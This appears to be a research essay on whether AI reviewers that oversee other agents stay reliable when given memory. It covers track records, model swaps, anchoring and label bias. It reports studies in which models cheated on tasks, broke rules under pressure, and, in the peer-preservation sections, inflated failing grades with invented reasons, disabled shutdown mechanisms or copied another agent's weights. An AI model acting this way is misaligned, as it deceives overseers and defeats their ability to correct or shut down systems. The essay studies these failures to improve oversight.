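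Other changes in conditions can matter as much. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents followed rules when an employee pressed them not to. In one set of tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule in at least 96% of trials under eight kinds of pressure. When the employee said the matter was urgent, it did so in 63% of trials if there was no fine for breaking the rule, and in 45% if there was a small fine. Another model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, followed the rule every time. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 25 trials, but a reviewer that had never seen GPT-OSS-120B under time pressure would have had little warning of the drop.

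A clean record in one kind of task may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another. *CheatBench* (2026) gave nine AI agents chances to cheat and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Agents that rarely cheated in one category of task could cheat often in another.

Easy tasks can also produce a clean record because they offer no opportunity for harm. Suppose the harmful agent in the earlier example causes harm in 5% of hard episodes and never in easy ones. If an agent has 100 clean episodes but only 10 were hard, only those 10 count as evidence, and the chance that it is harmful is still about 37%, even if the reviewer notices all harm.

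### A new model under an old name

Companies often replace the language model behind an agent while keeping its name, instructions and stored notes. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can outlast a particular model version or the computer that hosts it. When the model is replaced, the agent keeps its track record even though a different model now makes its decisions.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) notes that it is unclear how much an agent can change before it stops being the same agent. But a reviewer only needs to know whether the old record still predicts the aspects of the agent's behavior that could cause harm.

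Even a small doubt about whether an agent's record still applies after an update limits what that record can show. Suppose a clean history has reduced the chance that an agent is harmful to 0.6%, and its developer then updates the model. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the new model's conduct is unrelated to the old one's, in which case the agent is again 50% likely to be harmful. The overall chance that it is harmful then rises to about 5.5%, and a longer record from the old model could not bring it below 5%.

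Newer models aren't necessarily better behaved. On matched tasks in *CheatBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models cheated less when they found a planted opportunity to cheat, but they also found fewer of them. Some of an older model's good record may therefore reflect limited ability, which an upgrade would remove.

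Economists have studied a similar problem in the sale of business names. In *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999), customers can't see when a firm changes owners, and a good name is valuable because it carries the old owner's reputation. The model has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that customers may continue to trust a name even when they can see it change hands, and that this can be reasonable because of how firms sort themselves in the market for names. No such market decides which model inherits an agent's name, so telling a reviewer about an update doesn't by itself give it a reason to keep trusting the agent.

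A developer can test whether an agent still behaves the same way after an update. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes comparing the agent before and after the change, and counting a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same version. The tests have to cover what the agent does under pressure as well as the rules it says it follows, because it may promise to follow a policy and then break it. The comparison should also show whether the agent's instructions and notes are enough to preserve its behaviour. If its behaviour depends mostly on the underlying model, keeping those files through a model change doesn't justify trusting the agent as much as before.

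The reviewer's own model can also change. The old model may have detected a different share of harms, so the new one shouldn't treat the old approvals as if they met its own standard.

### The cost of ignoring history

Checking every agent as though it were new avoids misplaced trust but wastes effort on agents with well-verified records. In Perret and colleagues' model, a strategy that checked every round became much rarer once each check reduced the player's payoff. In the games with the strongest temptation to defect, the strategy that checked less after a good record was the most successful when this reduction was moderate, even with exploiters in the population. These results apply only partly to reviewing. Overlooking an accidental defection helps players in these games because it prevents a cycle of retaliation, but a reviewer that overlooks an accident may let real harm through.

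A reviewer without any history also can't direct its checks at repeat offenders. Suppose 10 of 100 equally busy agents cause all the harm, and the reviewer can check only a tenth of all actions. If it spreads its checks evenly, it will catch about a tenth of the harm. If it knew which 10 agents caused the harm, it could check everything they did and catch nearly all of it. The real gain would be smaller, because the reviewer first has to find the offenders and some will change their behavior.

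A discovered harm is usually stronger evidence about an agent than a clean episode. Suppose a good agent causes harm in 0.1% of episodes and a bad one in 5%. One discovered harm then multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by 50. If the agent was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the probability that it is bad rises to 98%. This holds whether the reviewer notices every harm or only a tenth of them, because poor detection reduces discoveries by the same proportion for both types of agent. Poor detection therefore weakens the case for relaxing checks after a clean record far more than the case for tightening them after a discovered harm.

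False alarms can still mislead the reviewer. If it also wrongly reports harm in 1% of harmless episodes, a single report raises the odds only about fivefold. A reviewer that checks a suspected offender more often will find more problems simply because it makes more checks, so it should compare agents by problems found per check rather than by the total.

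## Whether models favour agents they have dealt with before

A reviewer shows favouritism when it treats a familiar agent better than the agent's record justifies. To detect this, an experimenter can have a model judge the same work several times, changing only what the model remembers about the agent that produced it. If the work plainly fails the standard, a friendly history shouldn't change the verdict. The most relevant experiments come from research on how AI agents treat one another, and they only partly match this design.

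### Building trust between two copies of a model

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to make one AI agent trust another and then measured whether the first agent's behaviour changed. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3.

In some trials the two agents built rapport by chatting for three messages each before the test. In others the researchers wrote a friendly conversation and inserted it as though it had taken place. They also described the relationship in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. For example, they told the agent that it had worked with the other one for a long time. Some trials combined this kind of system prompt with a chat.

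The written conversation and the system prompt both resemble persistent memory. A model can't easily distinguish an invented transcript from a reloaded one, and a line about a long collaboration is much like a stored note on a named agent. But neither gave the model much reason to rely on its partner, because a developer's statement that two agents have long worked together is weak evidence of the partner's competence, and small talk is hardly evidence at all. As Buyl and colleagues point out, the agent couldn't verify whether its partner had ever helped it.

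The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and a persuasion test. In the questionnaire, they asked the agent 18 questions about whether its partner was dependable and predictable and whether it had faith in the partner, adapted from a psychological scale for people in close relationships. In the investment games, the agent chose how much of a budget of up to $100,000 to give a partner. In the usual version of such games, the partner receives a multiple of that sum and can return some of it. For the persuasion test, the researchers recorded the agent's default answer to a question, showed it its partner's argument for a different answer, and asked again. The test included 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

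Every way of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, and combining the system prompt with a chat generally worked best. The argument was word for word the same in every condition, so better arguments can't explain the difference. Even without any trust-building, the models changed their answers to between 36% and 78% of the contentious questions, depending on the model.

The other measures gave different results. After a chat, GPT-4o and Gemini reported more trust in their partner, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Only Gemini invested much more, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high. Across the versions of each method, the three measures were either weakly correlated or strongly negatively correlated. Asking a reviewer how much it trusts an agent would therefore reveal little about how easily that agent could persuade it to approve something.

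The persuasion result matters most for oversight, because agents often explain why they need to do something risky, and the same explanation may work better on a reviewer whose notes describe the agent as an old colleague. But the baseline in this study was a fresh conversation with no system prompt, so part of the effect may come from having any earlier dialogue in the context. Some evidence against this is that telling an agent only that its partner was another AI had a clearly weaker effect than describing a relationship. The test also concerned opinions on disputed questions, where changing one's mind isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas a reviewer usually has a rule to apply.

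### Grading an agent that might face shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models such a rule and a reason to break it. They told a model about its past dealings with another AI agent, then assigned it a task that would lead to that agent's shutdown if done faithfully. They call a model's attempts to protect the other agent peer-preservation. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this to some degree without being instructed to.

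*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the conditions in detail. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent from A to C on a year of financial results. These showed steady losses, so company guidelines required a C, which meant shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. Other tasks gave the model access to the shutdown settings or to the server that held the other agent's weights.

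The past dealings were cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. In some trials the model came across this history in a company file, and in others the system prompt also mentioned it. In the version closest to a reviewer with persistent memory, the model learned of the relationship only from a memory summary it retrieved before starting work.

Potter and colleagues found that models protected even uncooperative agents, but protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%. The journalist Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for an agent with a good history in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights elsewhere in up to 97%. These rates are for tampering and copying, so they don't show how often a reviewer would inflate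 a grade. Models did inflate grades, and Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and cited its trusted relationship with the other agent as one of its reasons.

None of these cases was ambiguous, so a model that raised a failing grade was going beyond anything the record could justify.

It is less clear that the models did this out of favour toward a familiar agent. They also protected agents they had got on badly with, which suggests a general reluctance to cause a shutdown. History explains only the difference in how they treated cooperative and uncooperative agents, since both faced the same threatened shutdown. Even that difference might not be favouritism, because a high trust score describes a useful agent as well as a friendly one, and a model might want to keep a useful agent for the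 company's sake. An experiment could test this by showing the model an equally good record that the agent had earned with a different partner. If the model then protected the agent less, that would show that the relationship itself matters.

The replication covered five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and history. In most tasks, a better history again led to more protection. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something behind its API. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its size, and the 99.7% figure may not apply to the model that customers use now.

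The replicators also replaced the AI agent with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. They kept the history the same and supplied it through the memory summary. In the four models they tested, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This counts against the first of Kwak's mechanisms, group identification, because a model that favoured other AIs should have protected the AI more than the human. The result is consistent with loyalty to a past partner, but equally with a reluctance to harm anyone.

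Other results from the replication make it hard to predict how a particular reviewer would behave. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more peer-preservation, but the effect of a good history appeared only intermittently. Before the replicators added a reminder, the smallest model retrieved its memory in only about 46% of trials, so in the rest it had no information about the relationship. Making models reason for longer increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so a developer can't assume that longer reasoning will make a reviewer fairer.

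Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Their possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that has taught models too broad an idea of harm. Google DeepMind had traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, but Song said her team's prompts didn't do this. That rules out one explanation, but the models could still be role-playing, because the scenario already contains much of a story, in which a fictional company keeps trust scores for pairs of agents and then asks one agent in a pair for a verdict that will end the other.

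The stakes are also higher than in ordinary review, where a refusal usually only delays the agent. A model that bends the rules to prevent a shutdown might not bend them to let a familiar agent install a software package.

### An AI manager and its shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and gave away too many discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop this. Cash set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many.

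Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" in a shared message channel.

Cash's approval rate of about 89% doesn't establish that the manager had grown too friendly with the shopkeeper, Claudius. The rate is lower than that of Codex's reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of Claudius's requests deserved approval, or whether Cash became more lenient as the months passed. No second manager with an empty context ruled on the same requests. Comparisons with the shop's earlier results don't settle the question either, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions.

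Anthropic offers two explanations, neither of which involves a relationship between the agents. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which could have made Claudius's requests look sensible to Cash from the first day. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Here they were being nice to the customers, who received the refunds.

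### Favouritism and sycophancy

Wanting to be nice to customers is closer to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell the person it is talking to what they want to hear. Both sycophancy and favouritism can produce an approval that an agent doesn't deserve. Favouritism, however, depends on which agent's work is under review and requires a history with that agent, while sycophancy can appear in the first exchange.

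Favouring another agent can even conflict with pleasing the user. In Potter and colleagues' grading tasks, the instructions called for an accurate grade, so a model acting only to please the user would have given one.

They are harder to separate when the agent's messages reach the reviewer as user messages. This was the case in Buyl and colleagues' experiment, where the questionnaire was also written in the partner's voice, with statements such as "I am thoroughly dependable". Buyl and colleagues suspect that the higher scores after a short chat came mainly from sycophancy. The experiment did not test this separately, but it would explain why the models' stated trust was such a poor guide to their behaviour. Claude Code's classifier is less exposed to this problem because it never receives the agent's prose.

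A reviewer that remembers its user could become more sycophantic without favouring one agent over another. For example, if its notes record that the user complains about interruptions, it might approve more requests from every agent that works for that user, including agents it has never dealt with.

A developer could tell these effects apart by keeping the stored history the same and attributing the new request to an unfamiliar agent. If the reviewer becomes stricter, it was relying on the first agent's identity, and the developer would still have to work out whether that agent's record justified the difference. If the reviewer stays just as lenient, the leniency has another cause, perhaps the user's known wishes, and hiding agents' names would not remove it.

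### When memory makes relations worse

Memory can also make models treat each other worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on four repeated games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Another was a Trust Game, related to Buyl and colleagues' investment games. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

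With no history, the models cooperated hardly at all in some of the games, including the Trust Game. Seeing the last two rounds made most of them much more cooperative, because they could respond to what the other player had just done. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. Some of the declines were steep:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
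|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods Game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however much they could see.

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a cycle of retaliation. One player defects, perhaps by chance, and the other defects in return. With a long memory, both moves stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds and make further defections more likely. To test whether the prompt's length was responsible, the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long one made of invented cooperative rounds. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the history's content mattered as well as its length.

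Asking models to reason before choosing often made the decline worse. The kind of reasoning also mattered. Training one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, when 80 rounds were visible.

Long histories also made the results less predictable. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation varied widely between runs of the same game, apparently because a few early moves could determine the rest of the game. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the individual percentages are uncertain. They cite similar instability in shorter games, where Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models could cooperate but often became unforgiving after the other player defected.

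### Why a review is different from a game

In these games, each player's points depend on the other player's choices, and the prompt instructed the models to maximise their total over the long run. Retaliation can help by discouraging further defections. A reviewer earns nothing from the agent it checks, and if the reviewer makes a mistake, the user is harmed. The reviewer therefore lacks the players' motive for trading favours and has less reason to retaliate.

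Cooperation has no clear equivalent in a review either. Approving a request gives the agent what it asked for, but the user may need the reviewer to refuse. If a long memory made a reviewer less "cooperative" towards an agent, the reviewer might catch more dangerous actions or block safe ones because of an old dispute. The games can't show which, because they have no third party whose interests a player is supposed to protect.

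The cycle of retaliation also requires both sides to retaliate, and an agent whose command the reviewer has refused will usually try something else instead. If the new attempt is acceptable, the next entry in the record is an approval. With a hundred approvals for every refusal, a typical reviewer's history looks much more like Liu and colleagues' invented cooperative rounds than like a game in which cooperation has broken down. If models respond to a log of verdicts as they did to those rounds, a long log would make the reviewer more lenient, except perhaps towards an agent it had recently refused several times. The reviewer wouldn't need any attachment to the agent for this to happen, because a model can continue a pattern of approvals without recognising whose requests they were.

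## Anchoring on an earlier verdict

Anchoring is the tendency of a value someone has just seen to pull their next judgement towards it, even if the value is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they saw and don't adjust far enough from it.

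Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an earlier verdict can be useful evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a piece of code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then learns that an earlier reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, called it safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the code is safe rises from 50% to 80%. If the earlier reviewer had tossed a coin, the probability should stay at 50%. It should also barely move if the earlier reviewer was the same model reading the same code, because that verdict mostly repeats evidence the reviewer already has.

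A change in judgment after seeing an earlier verdict is therefore not enough to show anchoring. An experimenter can isolate anchoring by choosing the earlier verdict at random, so that it is unrelated to the quality of the work.

### A failing score on an earlier draft

Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with scores. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 decent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

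The text was the same in all three conditions. In the first, the model received no history. In the second, the prompt described the text as a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random a model's output is) and obtained 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 runs.

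Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full history than with none:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
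| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, as its scores did not clearly change. The small rises in acceptance for the last two models could be due to chance. When many texts score close to the pass mark, a small change in score can change many verdicts, which is why Gemma-2-9B rejected noticeably more texts although its average score hardly changed.

The large number of runs makes the averages for these 20 texts precise, but 20 texts are a small sample of the work a reviewer might see. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to −1.14 with a different selection of similar texts. The models are also fairly old.

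It is debatable whether the models made a mistake. They couldn't have known that the score was random, and a careful person told that a draft had failed might also read the next one more sceptically. But the models had the whole revised text, and an old score is poor evidence about a text the reviewer can read. Kapetanovic and colleagues claim only that the judgements weren't independent of the history, not that the models knowingly followed a random number.

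The effect also doesn't always look like the one Tversky and Kahneman found. If judgements move towards a number seen earlier, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it knew the text was a revision, and about 4.36 with the full history, whatever the prior score was. It seems to have reacted to the failure of an earlier draft. But on one of the summaries, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The full history also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't show how much of the overall drop came from the prior score alone.

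Code review was the least affected kind of task, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three. This is mildly encouraging for the review of coding agents, but five texts is a small sample, and scoring a text for quality differs from deciding whether a command is safe to run.

All of the prior scores were below the pass mark, because Kapetanovic and colleagues were imitating a process in which work that passes doesn't come back. Their experiment shows that a failing score can persist, but it doesn't test whether an earlier pass would lead a reviewer to pass a poor text, which is the greater worry with a reviewer that approves nearly everything. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher numbers mostly raised the estimates of six language models, so upward anchoring is possible, but these were small, old models answering estimation questions.

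### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested category labels, using 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled them too and was right about half the time.

GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them with no history and 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. Merely describing the task as a revision made little difference (23.0% corrected). Even with no history, GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's mistake on 66% of these messages. Clearing the context removes the influence of an earlier answer, but it doesn't prevent errors that both models would make anyway.

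The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier verdict on each of the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. Without a history, GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly (76.3%). With the wrong label in the prompt, it changed 17 of those 167 (10.2%) to that label, and its accuracy fell to 68.5%.

Every earlier label in these tests was wrong, so the results measure the harm from deferring to them but not the benefit of deferring to correct labels. Even a classifier that picks the right label out of three only half the time provides some information. A developer deciding whether to show old labels would also need to test correct ones.

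Some of these wrong labels probably encouraged leniency. Of the 219 messages, 119 were drifting and 100 were prohibited. Any wrong label for a prohibited message was too lenient, while a wrong label for a drifting message could be too lenient or too harsh. If the researchers chose evenly between the two wrong labels for drifting messages, about 160 of the 219 labels were too lenient. But Kapetanovic and colleagues don't split the results by direction, so the 17 overturned judgements could be mostly lenient errors or mostly harsh ones.

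### Why reasoning and warnings had mixed results

The obvious remedies are to make the model reason through the criteria before it answers, or to tell it to disregard the history. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1. The scores for one summary were:

| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with a failing history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
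| Warning to disregard the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Reasoning raised the score the model gave without a history but barely changed the score it gave with one, so the gap widened. The results were similar for the 222 mislabelled messages. Without a history, reasoning raised the share the model corrected from 21.6% to 36.9%, but when the model could see the wrong label, it corrected only 22.5% even with reasoning.

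One likely reason is that the model has the earlier verdict in its context as it reasons, and can write an analysis that leads back to it, which a reader might not notice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models judging pairs of answers favoured whichever one had a recent date, but rarely mentioned the date in their written reasons. Two models acknowledged such a cue more openly, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 percentage points.

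The warning worked better on labels than on the summary. On the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 with a warning was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw a wrong label, and it changed only 4.3% of its correct judgements to that label. With the summary, the warning barely changed the overall drop, but it stopped the new score from rising with the old one.

This suggests an explanation for the difference. A wrong label does harm by pulling the model towards one particular answer, so a warning that makes the model ignore which label it saw removes most of the harm. A failing score can also lower the new mark by revealing that an earlier attempt failed, and the warning doesn't hide that. This explanation is tentative because the score test used a single text. The warning also didn't remove all the harm from labels. On the 222 messages that the older model had got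 wrong, the model with a warning corrected 29.7% when it didn't see the old label and 22.5% when it did.

The summary also shows how easily a developer could wrongly conclude that a warning worked. With a failing history, the warning raised the average score from 3.82 to 4.04, just enough to pass. But it raised the score without a history by about as much, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

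### When the earlier verdict says the work is safe

Research on software security comes closer to inherited approval. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable. The researchers told the models that an earlier analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable, and varied which result they reported. The models' average susceptibility to this earlier result, measured by the change in detections and false alarms, was 23.5%.

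Most of the models flagged less code after a "safe" result and more after a "vulnerable" one, though some did the reverse. An earlier "vulnerable" result made them flag more of everything, sometimes without identifying the actual flaw, but didn't make them better at finding flaws. A reviewer that becomes less ready to flag code after a "safe" result will miss more real problems.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false assurances are more harmful than false alarms. They gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from a program that checks code for missing safeguards. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safeguard was present, and others were false alarms that an existing safeguard was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never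 significantly reduced accuracy.

The difference seems to arise because a false alarm prompts the model to look for the safeguard, which it then finds, while a false assurance gives it no reason to look. Approvals in a verdict log may likewise sway a reviewer more than refusals do, since a reviewer is more likely to re-examine an action that someone has flagged. But Liu and Gao tested specific claims about code, which a reviewer can check more easily than a bare "approved".

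Prompt instructions did not reliably help here either, and the most promising one failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it had to check each note in a separate call and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

### A log with nearly one label

In these experiments, the earlier verdict was on the same piece of work or a previous draft of it. A verdict log mostly contains verdicts on other requests, which can affect a reviewer differently. Developers often teach a model a task by putting a few solved examples in its prompt, and a log has the same form, with each request followed by what looks like the right answer. If almost all of the examples have the same answer, the model may give that answer more often, which is called majority-label bias. Zhao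 and colleagues described this bias in 2021 in GPT-3, a much earlier OpenAI model. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels in the examples affected a model's output more than whether the labels were correct.

As a simplified example, suppose a run of approvals triples the odds that a model will approve any request that follows. A request with a 50% chance of approval would then have a 75% chance, while one with a 1% chance would rise only to about 3%. An approval-heavy log would therefore do little to get a blatantly dangerous command approved, but it could change the verdict on many close calls.

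A good record is some evidence that the next request is safe, but a request that is probably safe shouldn't always be approved. Suppose 99% of past requests were safe, and a new one has a feature that is ten times as common among dangerous requests as among safe ones. The chance that it is dangerous rises from 1% to about 9%. The request is still probably safe, but if it is to delete a customer database, a 9% risk is far too high. A model that just continues the pattern of approvals doesn't account for the harm a wrong approval could do.

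Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this bias in a model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four marked examples in the prompt. When three of the examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, where human annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% in another, where they accepted 63.5%. When one or two were acceptances, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the annotators'.

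Three rejections out of four therefore didn't make the model stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance strengthened that lean, while examples of rejection first had to overcome it. The evidence is thin, because only one set of examples had three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of questions. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and two years old.

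Other tests suggest that the bias is common but depends on the model. *BiasICL* (2025) found that models classifying medical images predicted a condition more often as the share of positive examples in the prompt grew. The increase was mostly steady, except in two cases where every example was positive, so results from a moderately lopsided log can't safely be extrapolated to a log that is 99% approvals. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) used short prompts about whether a text was positive or negative, and found a weaker bias in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

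### Past approvals of similar requests

The best evidence on current models comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases, and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a mode the store had advertised. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. In six attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the request when the past cases were marked "deny", but it approved all six times when the same cases were marked "approve".

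Across 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, changing the three labels from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 42 percentage points. On the same requests, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose by 33 points. In a separate set of requests under invented policies, the increase was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Recent models still show majority-label bias, at least when the examples closely resemble the new request.

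The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Yao and colleagues wrote two sets of past cases for each request, one that deserved approval under the policy and one that deserved denial. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, and the following shares when it did:

| What the past cases deserved | Approval rate with cases marked "deny" | With no decisions shown | With cases marked "approve" |
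|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

DeepSeek was stricter when shown three sound approvals than when shown no past cases. A plausible reason is that a doubtful request looks worse beside clearly good ones. For example, three hours of play stands out when all the approved customers had played for less than two. The facts of good cases lowered approval about as much for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so the extra strictness wasn't simply better judgement.

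DeepSeek was more lenient with a history than without one mainly when the log contained approvals that the past cases hadn't deserved. A log of almost all approvals may therefore do little harm if the approvals were sound and the reviewer can see what it approved. Logs that contain mistaken approvals are more dangerous. Logs that keep the verdicts but drop the details may be too, because the reviewer then has no strong cases to compare the new one with.

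Recorded denials had more influence than recorded approvals. Compared with the same cases without labels, "approve" added 11 to 14 points and "deny" removed 28 to 31. Ahmad and colleagues found that only acceptances had an effect, so there is no general rule about which label has more influence. It may depend on which decision the model tends to make without a label.

The effect was much smaller when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy. Changing their labels then moved DeepSeek's approval rate by about 9 points, and the true effect could be close to zero. For requests that mostly weren't close calls, the change was about 4 points. A coding agent's requests within one task can be near-copies, such as repeated attempts to reach the same server, so a log of one session may have more influence than a log of many unrelated tasks.

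Letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the effect of the labels from 55 to 38 points on the invented policies. Part of this reduction may have come from the model becoming stricter in general, since reasoning also cut its approval rate from 54% to 25% when it saw no past cases.

Correct past decisions may also help. On 24 cases that took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a deadline, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones. The difference between correct and wrong labels could be chance, but wrong labels did not visibly reduce accuracy on these cases, where the rule gave a definite answer.

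None of these tests used a log as long and lopsided as the one Codex's reviewer would build up at its 99% approval rate. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, came closer, using histories of up to 50 answers, 90% of them "yes". Across 12 models, these raised the share of "yes" answers to the next question by about five points. But the balance of labels may not be the cause. By the study's own formula, its figures mean that "yes" also became more common after histories of mostly "no" answers, although Temkit reports that these shifted the models towards "no". A separate check of two models' answer probabilities also found that "yes" became more common after these histories. Temkit also presented the earlier answers as the model's own, which could have added a pressure to stay consistent that a log of someone else's verdicts would not create.

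## Pressure to agree with one's own earlier answers

A reviewer that reads an old verdict may be reading one of its own. Consistency pressure is a model's tendency to agree with its own earlier answers. It differs from anchoring, in which the earlier answers come from outside the judging model, as the prior scores did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

An experimenter can separate anchoring from consistency pressure by showing a model the same earlier answer twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. Anchoring should be about equally strong in both cases, while consistency pressure should appear only when the answer seems to be the model's own. If a developer has to keep old verdicts, the way the software presents them may therefore affect how strong the consistency pressure is.

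### Second thoughts about latitude

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma then received advice attributed to another language model and could change its answer. The researchers had made up this adviser. They chose its recommendation and told Gemma how often it was right, from 50% of the time (no better than guessing) to 100%.

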